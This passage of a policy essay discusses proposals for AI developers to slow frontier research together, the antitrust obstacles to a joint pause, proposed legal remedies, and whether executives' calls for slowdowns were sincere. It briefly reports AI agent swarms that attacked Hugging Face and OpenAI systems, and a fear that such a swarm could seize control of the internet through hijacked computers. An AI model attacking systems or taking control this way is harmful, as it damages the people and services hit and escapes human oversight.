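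The record clearly shows temporary pauses, but not a lasting slowdown across the industry. A developer could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the share of its chips used for research every month and having its outside evaluators confirm the figures. Those figures would also show whether the company had moved chips from capability research to safety work or to serving customers.

### The antitrust obstacle

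A company can slow down alone, but an agreement with its rivals to slow down together might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as deals to fix prices. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) considers a plan in which companies would tell each other when a model failed a safety test, stop developing that kind of model, and restart once they had reduced the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available. But a court might see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the classic offences under the Act. Even under the rule of reason, the plan might be hard to defend, since preventing a catastrophe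 isn't obviously a benefit to competition.

A promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but helping would presumably require the other company's consent, and that consent could turn the promise into an illegal agreement. But the charter doesn't define which projects would qualify, so OpenAI could probably avoid keeping the promise.

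Most safety cooperation doesn't involve the pace of development. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power and setting technical standards. Even these activities can worry company lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but concentrated on models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

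Felstead proposes several remedies:

| Remedy | How it would work | Would it allow a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts would apply the rule of reason to temporary limits on output that reduce a specific danger | Possibly, if the pause met the conditions |
| Copy the exemption for sharing cybersecurity threats | Companies could exchange information about dangerous models | No, it would cover sharing information |
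| Restore and update the guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Regulators would describe which safety projects they considered acceptable | Only if they included pauses |
| Ask the Justice Department to review a plan | Companies would learn its view before they acted | Only if it approved that plan |

The first remedy would help pacing the most. The Act already protects some joint research and limits the damages courts can award, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would remove that exclusion only in response to a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability. A permanent limit on every developer's research share would need a broader exception or a government rule.

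Gan argues that the law should distinguish limits on research from agreements about prices or output. A company that used less computing power for research could use more to run its existing models for customers, so the supply of AI services might rise at first. Customers would still wait longer for better models. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall. Even the accord might cause legal trouble, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

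Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to giving the leading companies an antitrust waiver, saying it would let a few powerful labs from one country decide how fast everyone's technology could advance. This is a good reason to have a government set any limit in public. Companies also can't use antitrust law as an excuse for doing nothing. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws before working on safety, and it had already paused training without either.

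### Alarm or commercial advantage

Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people fully trust the motives of the industry or of safety advocates who come from inside it. There is evidence for both sincere and self-interested motives behind the September calls for a slower pace.

One explanation is that the executives were sincerely frightened by what their own systems had done. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. Many of the people who would know most about such dangers signed the July letter. OpenAI also said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

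Developers may have called for a slower pace out of self-interest, since a common limit would protect the companies already in front. If everyone slows down equally, the leaders keep their lead and smaller companies have less chance of catching up. China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. Preserving those advantages may be a sensible way to get rivals to cooperate, but a company that mainly cared about its position would want the same thing.

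Either self-interest or fear could explain why a developer kept racing after calling for a slowdown. As in the earlier example of two developers, even a selfish company could want a rule that bound everyone, and keep racing until it got one. A frightened developer might do the same if it thought that slowing down alone would let a more reckless developer take the lead.

A better test of sincerity is whether a company accepts disadvantages that its rivals don't face. Anthropic invited METR's evaluators in before any law required it, and adopted a waiting period, though a much shorter one than it recommended for the whole industry. Both steps suggest some sincerity, but the short wait also shows how little speed the company would give up alone. Anthropic's relatively weak October bill supports the more cynical view. OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence of sincerity because they stopped some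 of its most valuable research while its rivals could continue. But OpenAI had other reasons to stop, since another attack by its agents could have driven away customers and made strict regulation more likely.
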